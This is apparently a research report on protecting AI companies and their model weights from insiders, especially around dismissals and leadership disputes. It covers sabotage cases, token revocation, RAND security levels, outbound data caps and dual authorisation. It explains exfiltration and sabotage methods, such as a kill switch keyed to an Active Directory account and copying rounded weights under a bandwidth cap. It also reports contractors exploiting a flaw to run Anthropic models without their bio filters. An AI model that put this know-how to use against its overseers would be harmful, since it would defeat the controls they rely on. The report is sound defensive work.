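- **6:22 to 6:28 p.m.** He copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his company laptop to a USB drive.

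Muneeb kept his network access for at least an hour after he was dismissed, and he needed six minutes of it to do serious damage. His brother Sohaib lost access almost immediately. The comparison is unusually clean because the brothers had similar skills and the same grievance, and the company dismissed them at the same moment. Only Muneeb, who had a working login, could destroy anything. But Sohaib was still involved after his account was disabled. He was with Muneeb, and the indictment quotes him predicting a raid and talking about what they had to clean up.

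Neither brother had returned his laptop. The files Muneeb copied that evening were already on his laptop, so closing his network account would not have protected them. Three days later, prosecutors allege, an accomplice wiped both laptops by reinstalling the operating system. Muneeb took an identity card issued by a government agency when he drove to Texas on 24 February.

Opexus accepted much of the blame. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "the terminations were not handled in an appropriate manner". The company said it had since retrained its human-resources staff to follow its procedures, which suggests that it had a procedure for cutting access and somebody did not fully follow it. It also said it had helped customers restore their data.

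The brothers are not typical of dismissed employees. According to the Department of Justice, both pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access computers, including a government one, without authorisation, and went to prison. Opexus said that it checked seven years of their history before hiring them in 2023 and 2024, and decided to fire them when it learned of the convictions. The misconduct also began before the firing. Prosecutors charged that on about 1 February, more than two weeks before he lost his job, Sohaib trafficked in a password to a computer used by the EEOC.

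Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but changed his mind during the hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) explains why prosecutors could still use the statement of facts he had signed. Sohaib chose to represent himself, and a jury convicted him of charges related to the deletions. The court scheduled his sentencing for 9 September, and the maximum sentence is 21 years. The department's case page, last updated in July, also lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026, but not which brother it is for.

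### Davis Lu

The case of Davis Lu, a software developer in Houston, shows why cutting off access quickly may not be enough. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing the news site Cleveland.com, names his employer as Eaton, a power-management company based in Ohio. In 2018 a reorganisation reduced Lu's responsibilities and his access to systems. Security Affairs' *Former developer jailed after deploying kill-switch malware at Ohio firm* quotes the Justice Department's account of what followed.

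By 4 August 2019 Lu had put malicious code on the company's servers. Some of it ran in endless loops, creating new tasks without closing the old ones until the server crashed or froze. He also deleted colleagues' profile files and wrote a kill switch. Companies commonly keep a central directory of user accounts, in this case Microsoft's Active Directory, and an administrator cuts someone off by marking that person's entry as disabled. The kill switch checked whether Lu's own entry was disabled and, if so, would lock out everybody else. He had named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

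On 9 September 2019 the company placed Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. The code ran automatically and affected thousands of users worldwide. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The losses came to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

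Closing Lu's account triggered the damage, whereas at Opexus the damage came from an account that stayed open. Closing his account sooner after his removal would not have helped, because he needed no credential once the program was in place. To prevent the damage, the company would have had to find the code in the month or more between when he planted it and when he was removed. His resentment, like the defence administrator's, seems to have followed a reduction in his role. He remained a trusted employee with a grievance for about a year, from the reorganisation until his leave.

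### The ByteDance intern

The one well-known accusation of sabotaging model training inside an AI company was made against an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project run by its commercial technology team. The company said the interference did not affect its commercial products or its main large language models. It also said that rumours of sabotage involving more than 8,000 graphics chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated.

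ByteDance then sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to Chinese press reports, he acted out of resentment over how the team divided its computing resources. Most public information about the case comes from ByteDance, which had reasons to condemn the intern and to play down the damage.

If the accusation is true, the interference came before the dismissal, unlike in the Akhters' case. The ByteDance case is therefore not evidence that removing people from AI companies provokes sabotage, but it does suggest that a junior researcher with only the access needed to run experiments can spoil other people's experiments. A manager watching for poor performance would have had little reason to suspect him. Later in 2024, an image-generation paper with him as first author, written partly while he was at ByteDance, won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one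 of the field's leading conferences.

### What carries over to AI researchers and executives

AI researchers and infrastructure engineers are fairly similar to the people in these cases. They have technical jobs, often hold broad permissions, and write code that other people's work depends on. Lu's method would work well on a training cluster, which runs programs by many authors for weeks at a time. A few lines that check whether an account is still active could go unnoticed in those programs. If those lines slowly corrupted checkpoints, colleagues might blame the bad results on chance.

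The size of these losses is a much less reliable guide to what an AI developer could lose. In the 2005 study, 42% of organisations lost $20,000 or less. Opexus's customers could restore at least some data from copies. None of the three cases involved someone copying model weights, which can't be undone by restoring a backup.

There is even less evidence about executives. Almost nine in ten of the attackers Keeney and colleagues studied had technical jobs, and most of the rest were professionals such as editors, auditors and managers. A deposed chief executive probably wants something different from a dismissed administrator. Altman was trying to get his company back, and wrecking its models would have ruined it. An executive in that position has more reason to keep control of systems, or to take people and knowledge elsewhere, than to delete anything.

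The findings on using other people's access do seem to apply. A third of the saboteurs in 2005 used somebody else's login, in some cases with a password that a colleague had shared. A removed executive with loyal engineers may not even need a login, because the engineers could act on the executive's behalf. The studies contain little evidence about such help, because their insiders mostly worked alone. Collins and colleagues describe a trio who sabotaged an insurance-data company for more than eight months, and the Akhters were a pair, but no recorded case resembles several hundred employees taking a leader's side.

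Executives' lack of hands-on technical practice has also offered some protection when they keep a working login, but AI tools are weakening it. Prosecutors say that in February 2025 the Akhters were already turning to an AI tool whenever they did not know the database commands they needed.

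## What does it take to cut off a person's access at once?

To cut off a person's access, a company has to find every credential the person holds and disable each one. Opexus left one of the Akhter brothers with a working account, failing at the simplest part of this task. Even a company that disables the right account on time can still have hours or weeks of work left. The evidence on that work comes from government guidance, Microsoft's technical documentation and sabotage cases outside AI. AI companies have published little about how they cut off access, so applying this evidence to training clusters and AI agents is mostly inference.

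### What survives a disabled account

Most companies run a central sign-in system, which lets an employee log in once and then open email, code, documents and internal tools. An administrator can block new logins through that system by disabling the employee's account, but this doesn't necessarily end sessions that are already open.

When an employee logs in, the sign-in system issues an access token, a small signed piece of data that the employee's software presents to each application as proof of permission. It also issues a refresh token, which the software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Access tokens from Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, last an hour by default. Many applications check only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether the account still exists, so they accept a dismissed employee's token until it expires. According to the US Cybersecurity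 and Infrastructure Security Agency's guide *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), administrators can't revoke access tokens for Microsoft's office software. They can revoke the refresh token, so that the employee's software can't get a new access token when the current one expires.

Microsoft has been adding continuous access evaluation, a feature that cancels access tokens in near real time, but only in applications that support it. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) warn that cutting off every access token a user holds may be technically impossible in some systems. They recommend that tokens last no more than an hour, and less where the risk is higher. NIST (2026) announced the final version in September.

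Web applications often start their own session once the employee has logged in. Microsoft warns that its sign-in service cannot directly end such a session and that some applications may never check back with the service while the session lasts. A company can set up each application to remove the person automatically, but Microsoft's version of this process typically runs only every 20 to 40 minutes, and some applications need an administrator to remove the person by hand. An administrator also needs to remove by hand any accounts that staff opened directly with an outside cloud provider or software company.

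Some credentials don't go through central sign-in. For example, a researcher may have created a key a year ago so that a script could move checkpoints between the training cluster and cloud storage. The key may have no expiry date, and it still works after the researcher's account is closed. A shared password also still works for anyone who remembers it, so the company has to change it for everybody.

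Service accounts need more care, since other people's work may depend on them. SPARTA, a security catalogue for space systems, reproduces a NIST rule to disable accounts that are no longer associated with a user. Before an administrator applies this rule to a departed engineer's service account, somebody has to check what depends on the account and, if necessary, give it a new owner and new credentials.

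Cutting off access also means disabling the person's laptop and badge. An administrator can erase a company laptop remotely only when it connects to the internet, and until then the person can read whatever is stored on it. Different offices often manage badges and computer accounts. The Interagency Security Committee's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024), a guide for US federal agencies, describes a contractor's employee who lost their job just before a holiday weekend. The official in charge sent the badge office a message, which it did not see until the following week. Over the weekend, the former employee entered a government building, took restricted documents and left a threatening letter for the company's leaders.

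### AI agents with an employee's permissions

An AI agent that works for an employee also needs credentials, and whether it keeps its access after the employee is dismissed depends on whose credentials it uses. If it uses the employee's own login, it loses access at about the same time as the employee, after the last token expires. If someone gave it a service account or a long-lived key, it may keep following the dismissed employee's last instructions for as long as those credentials work, possibly without anyone else knowing. Most such agents would be doing something harmless, such as running tests overnight, but the company might not be able to tell from the logs which employee had started them.

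Companies can reduce this problem before anyone leaves by giving every agent its own identity, a named human owner and narrow permissions that expire unless the owner renews them. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed filings on AI agents that NIST received in March 2026 and found that the most common requests included agent identities with limited credentials, only the privileges needed for each task, and monitoring with a way to undo an agent's actions. For software that renews its own tokens without a human present, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend extra controls, such as registering the device it runs on.

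Practice seems to be behind. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust warns that organisations are deploying agents with broad and often persistent permissions. BeyondTrust sells products that manage such permissions, so he has a commercial interest in the warning.

### The exposure window

The exposure window can be written as a simple formula. For each credential, let r be the delay between the person's removal and the moment someone revokes that credential, and let t be how long it still works afterwards. The window, W, is the largest total among all the person's credentials:

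W = max(r + t)

The figures below are invented.

| Credential | r | t | r + t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central account, for new logins | 5 minutes | 0 | 5 minutes |
| Access token already issued | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Building badge | 15 minutes | 0 | 15 minutes |
| Outside web application | 40 minutes | 0 | 40 minutes |
| Forgotten storage key, found on day 30 | 30 days | 0 | 30 days |

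The forgotten key lengthens W from 65 minutes to 30 days, and disabling the account in one minute rather than five would not have shortened it. A company that already acts within minutes therefore gains more from a better list of credentials than from acting faster.

The delay r can be negative, because an administrator can act before the person hears the news. If the administrator revokes the refresh token an hour before the meeting, the last access token expires as the meeting begins. But the person's applications will start prompting for a new login during that hour, and the person may guess why.

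W measures time, not damage. Five minutes of administrator access to the cluster might do more harm than thirty days of access to a room-booking system, so it makes sense to calculate W separately for the credentials that reach model weights, backups and security settings. The formula also leaves out harm that needs no credential after the removal, such as code planted in advance, files on an offline laptop or help from a loyal colleague. A company can calculate W only for credentials it knows about, so the company in the example believes until day 30 that its window closed after 65 minutes.

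### What 46 sabotage cases add

*Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis* (Flynn, Clark and colleagues, 2013) used 46 cases from CERT's database to examine four defences. An employer could limit and monitor remote work outside a person's usual hours, increase monitoring around a dismissal or other bad news, block remote logins to a colleague's account from an unfamiliar machine, or remove every means of access when someone leaves.

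A termination procedure includes closing the person's accounts and any open connections, collecting hardware and badges, and changing the passwords on shared accounts, network equipment and test accounts. The employer also tells all co-workers that the person has left. For this to work, Flynn and colleagues advise employers to keep a running record of every account assigned to each employee.

Only 27 of the 46 case files showed whether the insider had used access after termination, and in 17 of those (63%) the insider had. Because the other 19 files lacked this information, the share among all 46 could be anywhere from 37% to 78%. Flynn and colleagues could also date 28 attacks relative to the end of the job. Five began before it, eight on the same day and fifteen afterwards. The day the job ended was therefore the most common single day for an attack to begin, but eight of 28 is not the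 majority that Flynn and colleagues report.

Ten of the fifteen attacks began at least 30 days after the person had left, long after any one-hour token would have expired. Those insiders probably used an account nobody had closed, a password nobody had changed or a way in that nobody else knew about. The typical late attack is therefore closer to the forgotten key in the worked example than to the leftover token.

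Flynn and colleagues call their results inconclusive. They had not shown that different researchers would code the same files in the same way, and they knew of nobody who had tried the four defences. Their study, like CERT's earlier ones, also had no figures for insiders who did no harm. They illustrate this last problem with arrest records. In an earlier analysis, 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, but 30% of all American adults have been arrested by the age of 23.

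### What NIST and CISA advise

US government guidance agrees on what to do and varies widely on how fast to do it. The usual reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue better known as SP 800-53, which NIST wrote mainly for federal systems. Its control on personnel termination, PS-4, has five parts, which *PS-4 Personnel Termination* reproduces. When someone's employment ends, the organisation must:

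- disable the person's system access within a period that the organisation chooses;
- revoke the person's credentials;
- hold an exit interview that covers security;
- recover property such as badges, keys and hardware tokens;
- keep its own access to information and systems that the person controlled.

For the highest-risk systems, Open Security Architecture also lists a requirement to automatically notify the right staff or disable access. According to NIST's commentary, quoted in TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, prompt action is essential when an employer dismisses someone for cause, and organisations sometimes consider disabling accounts before telling the person.

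NIST left the time limit blank, and organisations have set very different ones. TAMU-CC, a university in Texas, allows 72 hours after the last day unless a manager directs otherwise. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, allows four hours in its low-risk category, according to Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)*. myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination* lists one hour for services that handle US defence data. If an organisation takes the full four hours to disable an account, a token could remain valid for a fifth hour.

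Another control, AC-2(13), applies to people who are still employed. It requires an organisation to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a set time of discovering the risk, and FedRAMP's limit is one hour (Cloudaware's *AC-2(13) Disable Accounts for High-risk Individuals (M)(H)*). NIST defines high-risk individuals as people for whom reliable evidence indicates that they intend to use their access to cause harm, or that an adversary will cause harm through them. Losing a boardroom vote doesn't meet that definition, so a company that used this control against one side of a leadership dispute would need evidence about the individual and somebody neutral enough to judge it.

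The Interagency Security Committee, which CISA hosts, sorts departures by risk. Its checklists suggest disabling all access within one hour of notice for a high-risk departure, four hours for a moderate-risk one, and 18 hours for a low-risk one, such as a retirement. For the two riskier groups, the same guide also advises removing access at nearly the same time as the meeting. That advice is stricter and, given how quickly Muneeb Akhter worked, more sensible. The guide's examples don't fit executives well. Dismissal for poor performance counts as high risk, but a layoff counts as moderate, and so might the removal of a chief executive who has quarrelled with the board. However, the committee tells agencies to adjust the level for the person's behaviour, access and knowledge.

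CISA updated its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the updated guide advises organizations handling involuntary departures to coordinate with IT and security staff, remove physical and remote access according to risk, recover equipment, and allow no unescorted visits afterwards. Press accounts differ about how the guide treats AI. Security Today reports a warning that privileged insiders could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, while SecureWorld says the AI material covers only the deception of employees. SecureWorld adds that the guide doesn't cover AI agents or other machine identities, which leaves out some of the credentials that an AI company would find hardest to trace.

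*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, deals with the subject briefly. It sets requirements for the highest of RAND's five levels of protection for model weights, and its contributors include people from several leading companies. Under AC-2(13), a company would suspend a person's access when it finds signs of risk while monitoring staff. The draft adds nothing to PS-4, but it covers only measures that take years to prepare, and NIST's existing requirements still apply.

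### The order of work for a planned removal

A board or manager who plans a removal can prepare most of the steps for cutting off access before the person knows. The sequence below combines advice from the Interagency Security Committee, Flynn and colleagues, and Microsoft with some inferences about AI companies.

1. Make an inventory. List the person's accounts, keys, devices and badges, the shared passwords they know, the agents and service accounts they created, and any system that only they can run. This is much easier if the company keeps such a list for everyone, because nobody then has to ask the person's colleagues suspicious questions.
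2. Inform a small group. It needs someone from human resources, a lawyer, and people who can operate the sign-in system, the cluster, the cloud accounts and the doors. The committee recommends a contact list and prepared messages that give the timing and tell each recipient exactly what to do.
3. Cut everything off together, at a time fixed to the meeting. In Microsoft's order, an administrator disables the account, revokes its refresh tokens and then disables the person's devices. Others end sessions in separate applications, cancel keys and deactivate the badge at the same moment. The help desk has to know as well. In a 2022 case that the committee describes, a government employee on leave, who had already deleted security files, asked for an exemption from the username and password requirement, and staff refused.
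4. Change the shared secrets. These include every password and key that the person could have read, even if no log shows that they did.
5. Preserve the logs and the laptop. Erasing a laptop remotely protects the data on it but also destroys evidence, and Microsoft warns that nobody can recover the data afterwards. Logs should last for months. Research that CISA cites puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days, so a company that deletes logs after 30 days may lose the ones it needs.
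6. Review recent activity. Reviewers look for large downloads, new accounts and keys, changed permissions and unfamiliar scheduled jobs. On a training cluster they would also need to read recent changes to shared code, since Davis Lu planted his more than a month before his employer put him on leave.
7. Hand over whatever the person ran alone. A new owner takes over each system, checks that it still works and replaces its credentials. This comes last only because it takes longest, and a company that insists on two owners for every important system will have done most of it already.

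The committee also advises security staff to stay alert for two to three months after a high-risk departure. That period would have covered some, but not all, of the late attacks in Flynn and colleagues' cases.

### When a team leaves, or the administrator does

A company is more likely to miss a credential when it removes a whole team than when it removes one person. Suppose that each person holds 40 credentials and that the company has an independent 1% chance of overlooking each one. For one person, the chance of overlooking at least one credential is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. For ten people, it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. In the second case, the company should assume that it has missed something and concentrate on the systems where a missed credential would matter most. Replacing every key that opens the weight storage may be quicker than working out which keys the ten people held.

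CISA's instructions on refresh tokens include a command that revokes them for every user at once, so that everyone has to log in again. CISA intends the command for attacks by outsiders and warns that it may disrupt operations. It could also help after a mass departure, if administrators first disable the departing employees' accounts so that only the remaining staff can log back in. It would not revoke keys or change shared passwords, and it requires an administrator who has stayed to run it.

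Access is harder to cut off when the person being removed runs the access system. In Microsoft's service, a fairly junior administrator can disable an ordinary account, but only someone with a more powerful role can disable another administrator's. If the departing person is the only one with that role, nobody else at the company can disable their account. Companies keep emergency accounts for such situations. Microsoft advises storing the credentials securely, limiting knowledge of them to authorised people, and keeping the emergency accounts for cloud and in-house systems independent of each other. The departing administrator probably knows the credentials and may have set them up, so someone else has to test the emergency account beforehand and change its credentials at the moment of removal.

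Flynn and colleagues give the example of a chief technology officer whose employer fires her for poor performance. A week later she logs in to a system administrator's account and plants code to delete the company's backups. Closing her own account would not have stopped her. When a company removes an administrator, it has to check every privileged account, including any it doesn't recognise, and someone else has to hold a copy of the logs. The company may need outside help, which it has to arrange before the dismissal meeting, because the cloud provider's support staff will not know whom to believe.

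### The costs of cutting people off fast

Immediate removal has drawbacks every time, but it prevents harm only in the rare cases when the person would have caused some. Someone who is cut off can't finish explaining how a system works or which of several checkpoints is the good one. Flynn and colleagues note that removing access thoroughly is expensive, and warn that close monitoring can make loyal employees feel distrusted. An engineer who loses access without warning after years of good work might reasonably feel the same.

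Cutting someone off abruptly may create some of the anger it is meant to guard against. The Interagency Security Committee seems to take this possibility seriously, since it tells managers to treat the person with dignity, listen without arguing, extend benefits where they can, and choose a time for collecting belongings that spares the person embarrassment. No study has measured whether people who lose access abruptly become more likely to attack than people who keep it for a while, but even if they do, they have less access to use in an attack.

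Cutting off a person's access can stop a training run by mistake, but this usually loses the company only some hours or days of computing, which is far less harmful than a stolen copy of the weights. For credentials that reach weights, backups or security settings, this favours removing access at or just before the dismissal meeting and accepting some disruption. The argument is weaker for calendars, payroll pages and personal messages, where waiting a day does the company little harm and makes the removal much easier on the person.

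Companies can reduce most of these drawbacks while still cutting off access at once. Administrators can disable accounts rather than delete them, so that a mistake can be reversed, which helps when a dismissed leader may be back within five days. The company can pay the departing person to explain systems while a colleague operates them. And if everyone with the same permissions loses them in the same way on leaving, including people who resign on good terms, the loss doesn't imply suspicion of anyone in particular. But the company then loses the ordinary handover from people who were never a threat, so this rule suits a few dozen holders of the most dangerous permissions better than a whole workforce.

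## Can model weights be protected from people who are still trusted?

Cancelling someone's credentials doesn't remove copies of the weights they have already made. A company therefore needs controls that also apply to people it still trusts. Since 2024, specialists, many of them from AI companies, have published detailed designs for such controls. These designs are based on expert judgement rather than published tests, and how well they would work in a leadership dispute can only be inferred.

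### RAND's five levels

Discussions of the subject mostly use a scale that RAND introduced in a 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and another twelve worked on security in government or industry. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, asked the experts how feasible each was for attackers of different strengths, and worked out what a company would need to stop each class of attacker.

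| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop | Some of the measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies, few people, interfaces that don't release the weights |
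| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Outbound limits built into hardware, logs that nobody can edit |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, nobody working alone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 addresses and added them at SL3, though it called them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full and still have little protection from its own engineers.

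At SL3, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights, and only in an environment that restricts what comes out. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on isolated machines, and up to 20 could make copies. The copies would stay in a few central places. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve each new full copy.

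Everyone else would use the weights through an interface that doesn't release them. To fine-tune a model, for example, a researcher would send numbers in and get numbers back without opening the file. Such an interface is hard to design. If a function returns even a single weight, an engineer can call it a trillion times to collect the rest. An engineer who can choose how the system scores the model's errors can also work out the weights from the scores. RAND therefore wants the security team to certify each interface as difficult to abuse.

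An incident at Anthropic in 2026 gives some evidence that this separation is useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for work they had not been assigned. They had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, this included access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Nobody took any weights, but the contractors may never have wanted them, and contractors who label data are much further from the weights than an engineer who runs the cluster. The interface also did not stop them from misusing the model.

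### The draft standard for SL5

In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They expect such an attacker to recruit or plant insiders, so many of their measures apply to trusted staff.

The company's most sensitive work would run on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in enclaves within that network. Each enclave would be confined to a single site and contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as training systems. Programs would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before entering an enclave, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. Researchers could experiment more freely on the rest of the network, where they would access the model through an interface.

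Hardware at the enclave's edge would limit how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this limit to hold even if every alarm fails. It works only if the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately needs to come out. Transfers too large for this limit, such as moving a model to another site, would go on encrypted drives.

Under dual authorisation, the system would block sensitive operations on the weights until two people approved them. One of the two must be a custodian, someone cleared to the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. The company could enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. Two authorised people would have to be present in the secure areas at all times, and non-custodians would need a custodian to escort them.

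The staff levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, classify jobs by what they give access to, whereas RAND's SL1 to SL5 classify a company's defences.

| Staff level | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality, and acknowledging that the company monitors activity |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also acknowledging the dual-authorisation rules, and giving notice of travel |
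| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company interviews people who know the candidates for the top two levels. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help. They also say it is unresolved whether the monitoring is feasible under privacy law in California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters.

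The restrictions after leaving apply only to custodians, so an infrastructure engineer at SenL-4 could leave without being bound by them. The draft leaves their terms to a separate document. As contractual promises, they may deter a custodian who expects to be sued, but they can't retrieve a copied file.

### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a file over a network, T, depends on the file's size in bytes, S, and the speed of the connection in bits per second, R. Since a byte is eight bits:

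T = 8S / R

Copying 2 terabytes of model weights would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 18.5 days.

In the earlier worked example, the exposure window was 65 minutes if the last working credential was a leftover access token, and 30 days if it was a forgotten storage key. Without a cap, even 65 minutes would be long enough to copy the whole file twice. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, someone with the token could copy only about 5 gigabytes, or a quarter of one per cent of the file, but someone with the storage key could still copy all of it with eleven days left. To prevent a full copy within 30 days, the company would have to set the cap below about 6 megabits per second.

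Even that overstates the protection, because a thief doesn't need the file at full precision. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could round the weights to 4 bits each and take a quarter of the data, and the model would still work fairly well. RAND recommends assuming this and adding a wide margin by treating the file as no more than a tenth of its actual size. Under that assumption, the cap of 10 megabits per second would delay the theft by less than two days.

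| Outbound limit | Full file, 2 terabytes | Rounded copy, 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's ceiling for an isolated SL5 network) | 40 months | 10 months |
| 5% of the file a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |

An insider the company still trusts can start copying on their first day with access and continue until somebody notices, so the exposure window is the wrong measure for them. The last two rows are therefore more relevant than a cap that makes copying take only slightly longer than a forgotten key keeps working. Even at 5% a year, an insider who copied without interruption would have the rounded copy after five years, although newer models would probably have overtaken it by then.

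The cap also has to limit everyone's combined output, because personal quotas aren't enough. RAND suggests that a company might give each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 160 years to extract 2 terabytes, but all 50 together would need only 40 months, or ten for the rounded copy. Fifty full quotas would also far exceed the total limit RAND gives as an example for the same environment, which is 1% of the file a year.

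RAND's experts argued heatedly about outbound limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they were picturing different uses. For a 2-terabyte model, a limit of 5% of its size a year allows about 3 kilobytes a second, or some 500 words of plain text every second. A research group might manage on that if it summarised its results before sending them out, but a chatbot with millions of users could not. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have internal research in mind, and expect it to account for a growing share of a leading model's value.

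A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a thumb-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes. The draft's rule that large transfers travel on encrypted drives adds to this problem, because the company would routinely be making portable copies. Those copies would be only as safe as their encryption keys and the two people who approve each transfer.

### When both approvers are on the same side

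Dual authorisation works well against a lone insider. Suppose one employee in a thousand would agree to copy the weights improperly. If the two approvers decide independently, the chance that both would agree is one in a million.

In a leadership dispute, people don't decide independently. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter supporting Sam Altman in 2023. If two approvers had been employees picked at random that week, the chance that both had signed would have been at least 82%. Signing a letter is much less serious than copying weights, and there is no sign that any of the signers considered doing so. But people who believe that a board is destroying their company might think that copying the weights would save their work. An engineer who would refuse a thief might well approve the same command for a longtime colleague who wants to keep the work safe until the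 leader they consider rightful returns.

Giving fewer people access to the weights makes a lone traitor less likely, but it may make it more likely that those with access act together. If only twenty people can copy the weights, they probably work closely together and may well have the same boss. If the board removes that boss, they might all leave in the same week.

A company could require more than two approvals, but this would make a lockout easier. If an operation needs approval from k of n custodians, any k of them acting together can copy the weights, and any n − k + 1 can block every operation by refusing or leaving. With five custodians, raising the threshold from two to four increases the number needed to copy from two to four, but reduces the number needed to block from four to two. The numbers needed to copy and to block always add up to n + 1, so the company can make copying harder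 without making a lockout easier only by appointing, and therefore trusting, more custodians.

RAND's top security level forbids any backup way to recover a lost key. This rule is sensible against foreign spies, but it would make a lockout during a boardroom fight more dangerous. If too many custodians left with their parts of a split key, the company could permanently lose whatever that key protected.

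A better remedy is to choose approvers who are unlikely to leave together. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends dividing tasks so that no single person or team can carry out an operation with broad impact. One approver might come from research and another from security or legal affairs, under different executives. NIST's commentary on dual authorisation also suggests rotating the duty. Rotation should help against two people who slowly become accomplices, but it would do little when nearly the whole company takes one side.

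RAND also describes keeping the weights inside a sealed, tamper-proof device that can run or fine-tune the model but has no command for exporting the weights. Even twenty custodians who all agreed to an export could not get one. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models, and many design questions were open. The weights might also have to exist outside the device during training, when a group of insiders acting together could still copy them.

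### When an executive orders an exception

Most of these controls assume that a company's leaders enforce them. RAND requires an executive's approval for full copies, which works only if that executive is not the one who wants the copy. A chief executive who expects to be fired on Friday could order a transfer to a new data centre on Wednesday, and the two approvers would see an ordinary request from the person entitled to make it. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its secure areas meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask how much assurance this gives, since a chief executive could pressure or replace either official.

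Some measures would make an improper exception slower or more visible. At SL4, RAND calls for a wait of at least 24 hours before approving any proposed change to the code that guards the weights, so that several people can see it and object. OpenAI's crisis lasted five days, so a 24-hour delay would probably expose a secret change but end before the dispute was settled. RAND also calls for a security team with the power to refuse leadership, and written instructions on whom staff should contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official seems involved in improper access.

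An outbound limit built into hardware is harder to waive than one set in software. An administrator can change a software setting from home in a minute. Widening a physical link requires someone to enter a guarded room with a second authorised person and replace equipment. An executive could still arrange that, but more people would have to take part, and each could refuse or report it.

Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that AI companies protect their models from insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company can follow this recommendation only if someone other than the chief executive controls the safeguards.

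### Harms that fit under the cap

An outbound limit protects weights because they are enormous, but it does little to protect most other things an insider might want to take, which are small. At 10 megabits per second, an insider could send out 5 gigabytes in 65 minutes, enough for a great deal of source code and years of research notes. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, which someone could memorise.

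Source code also leaks by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the models that AI companies use internally, reports that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of its Claude Code application to the public in March of that year.

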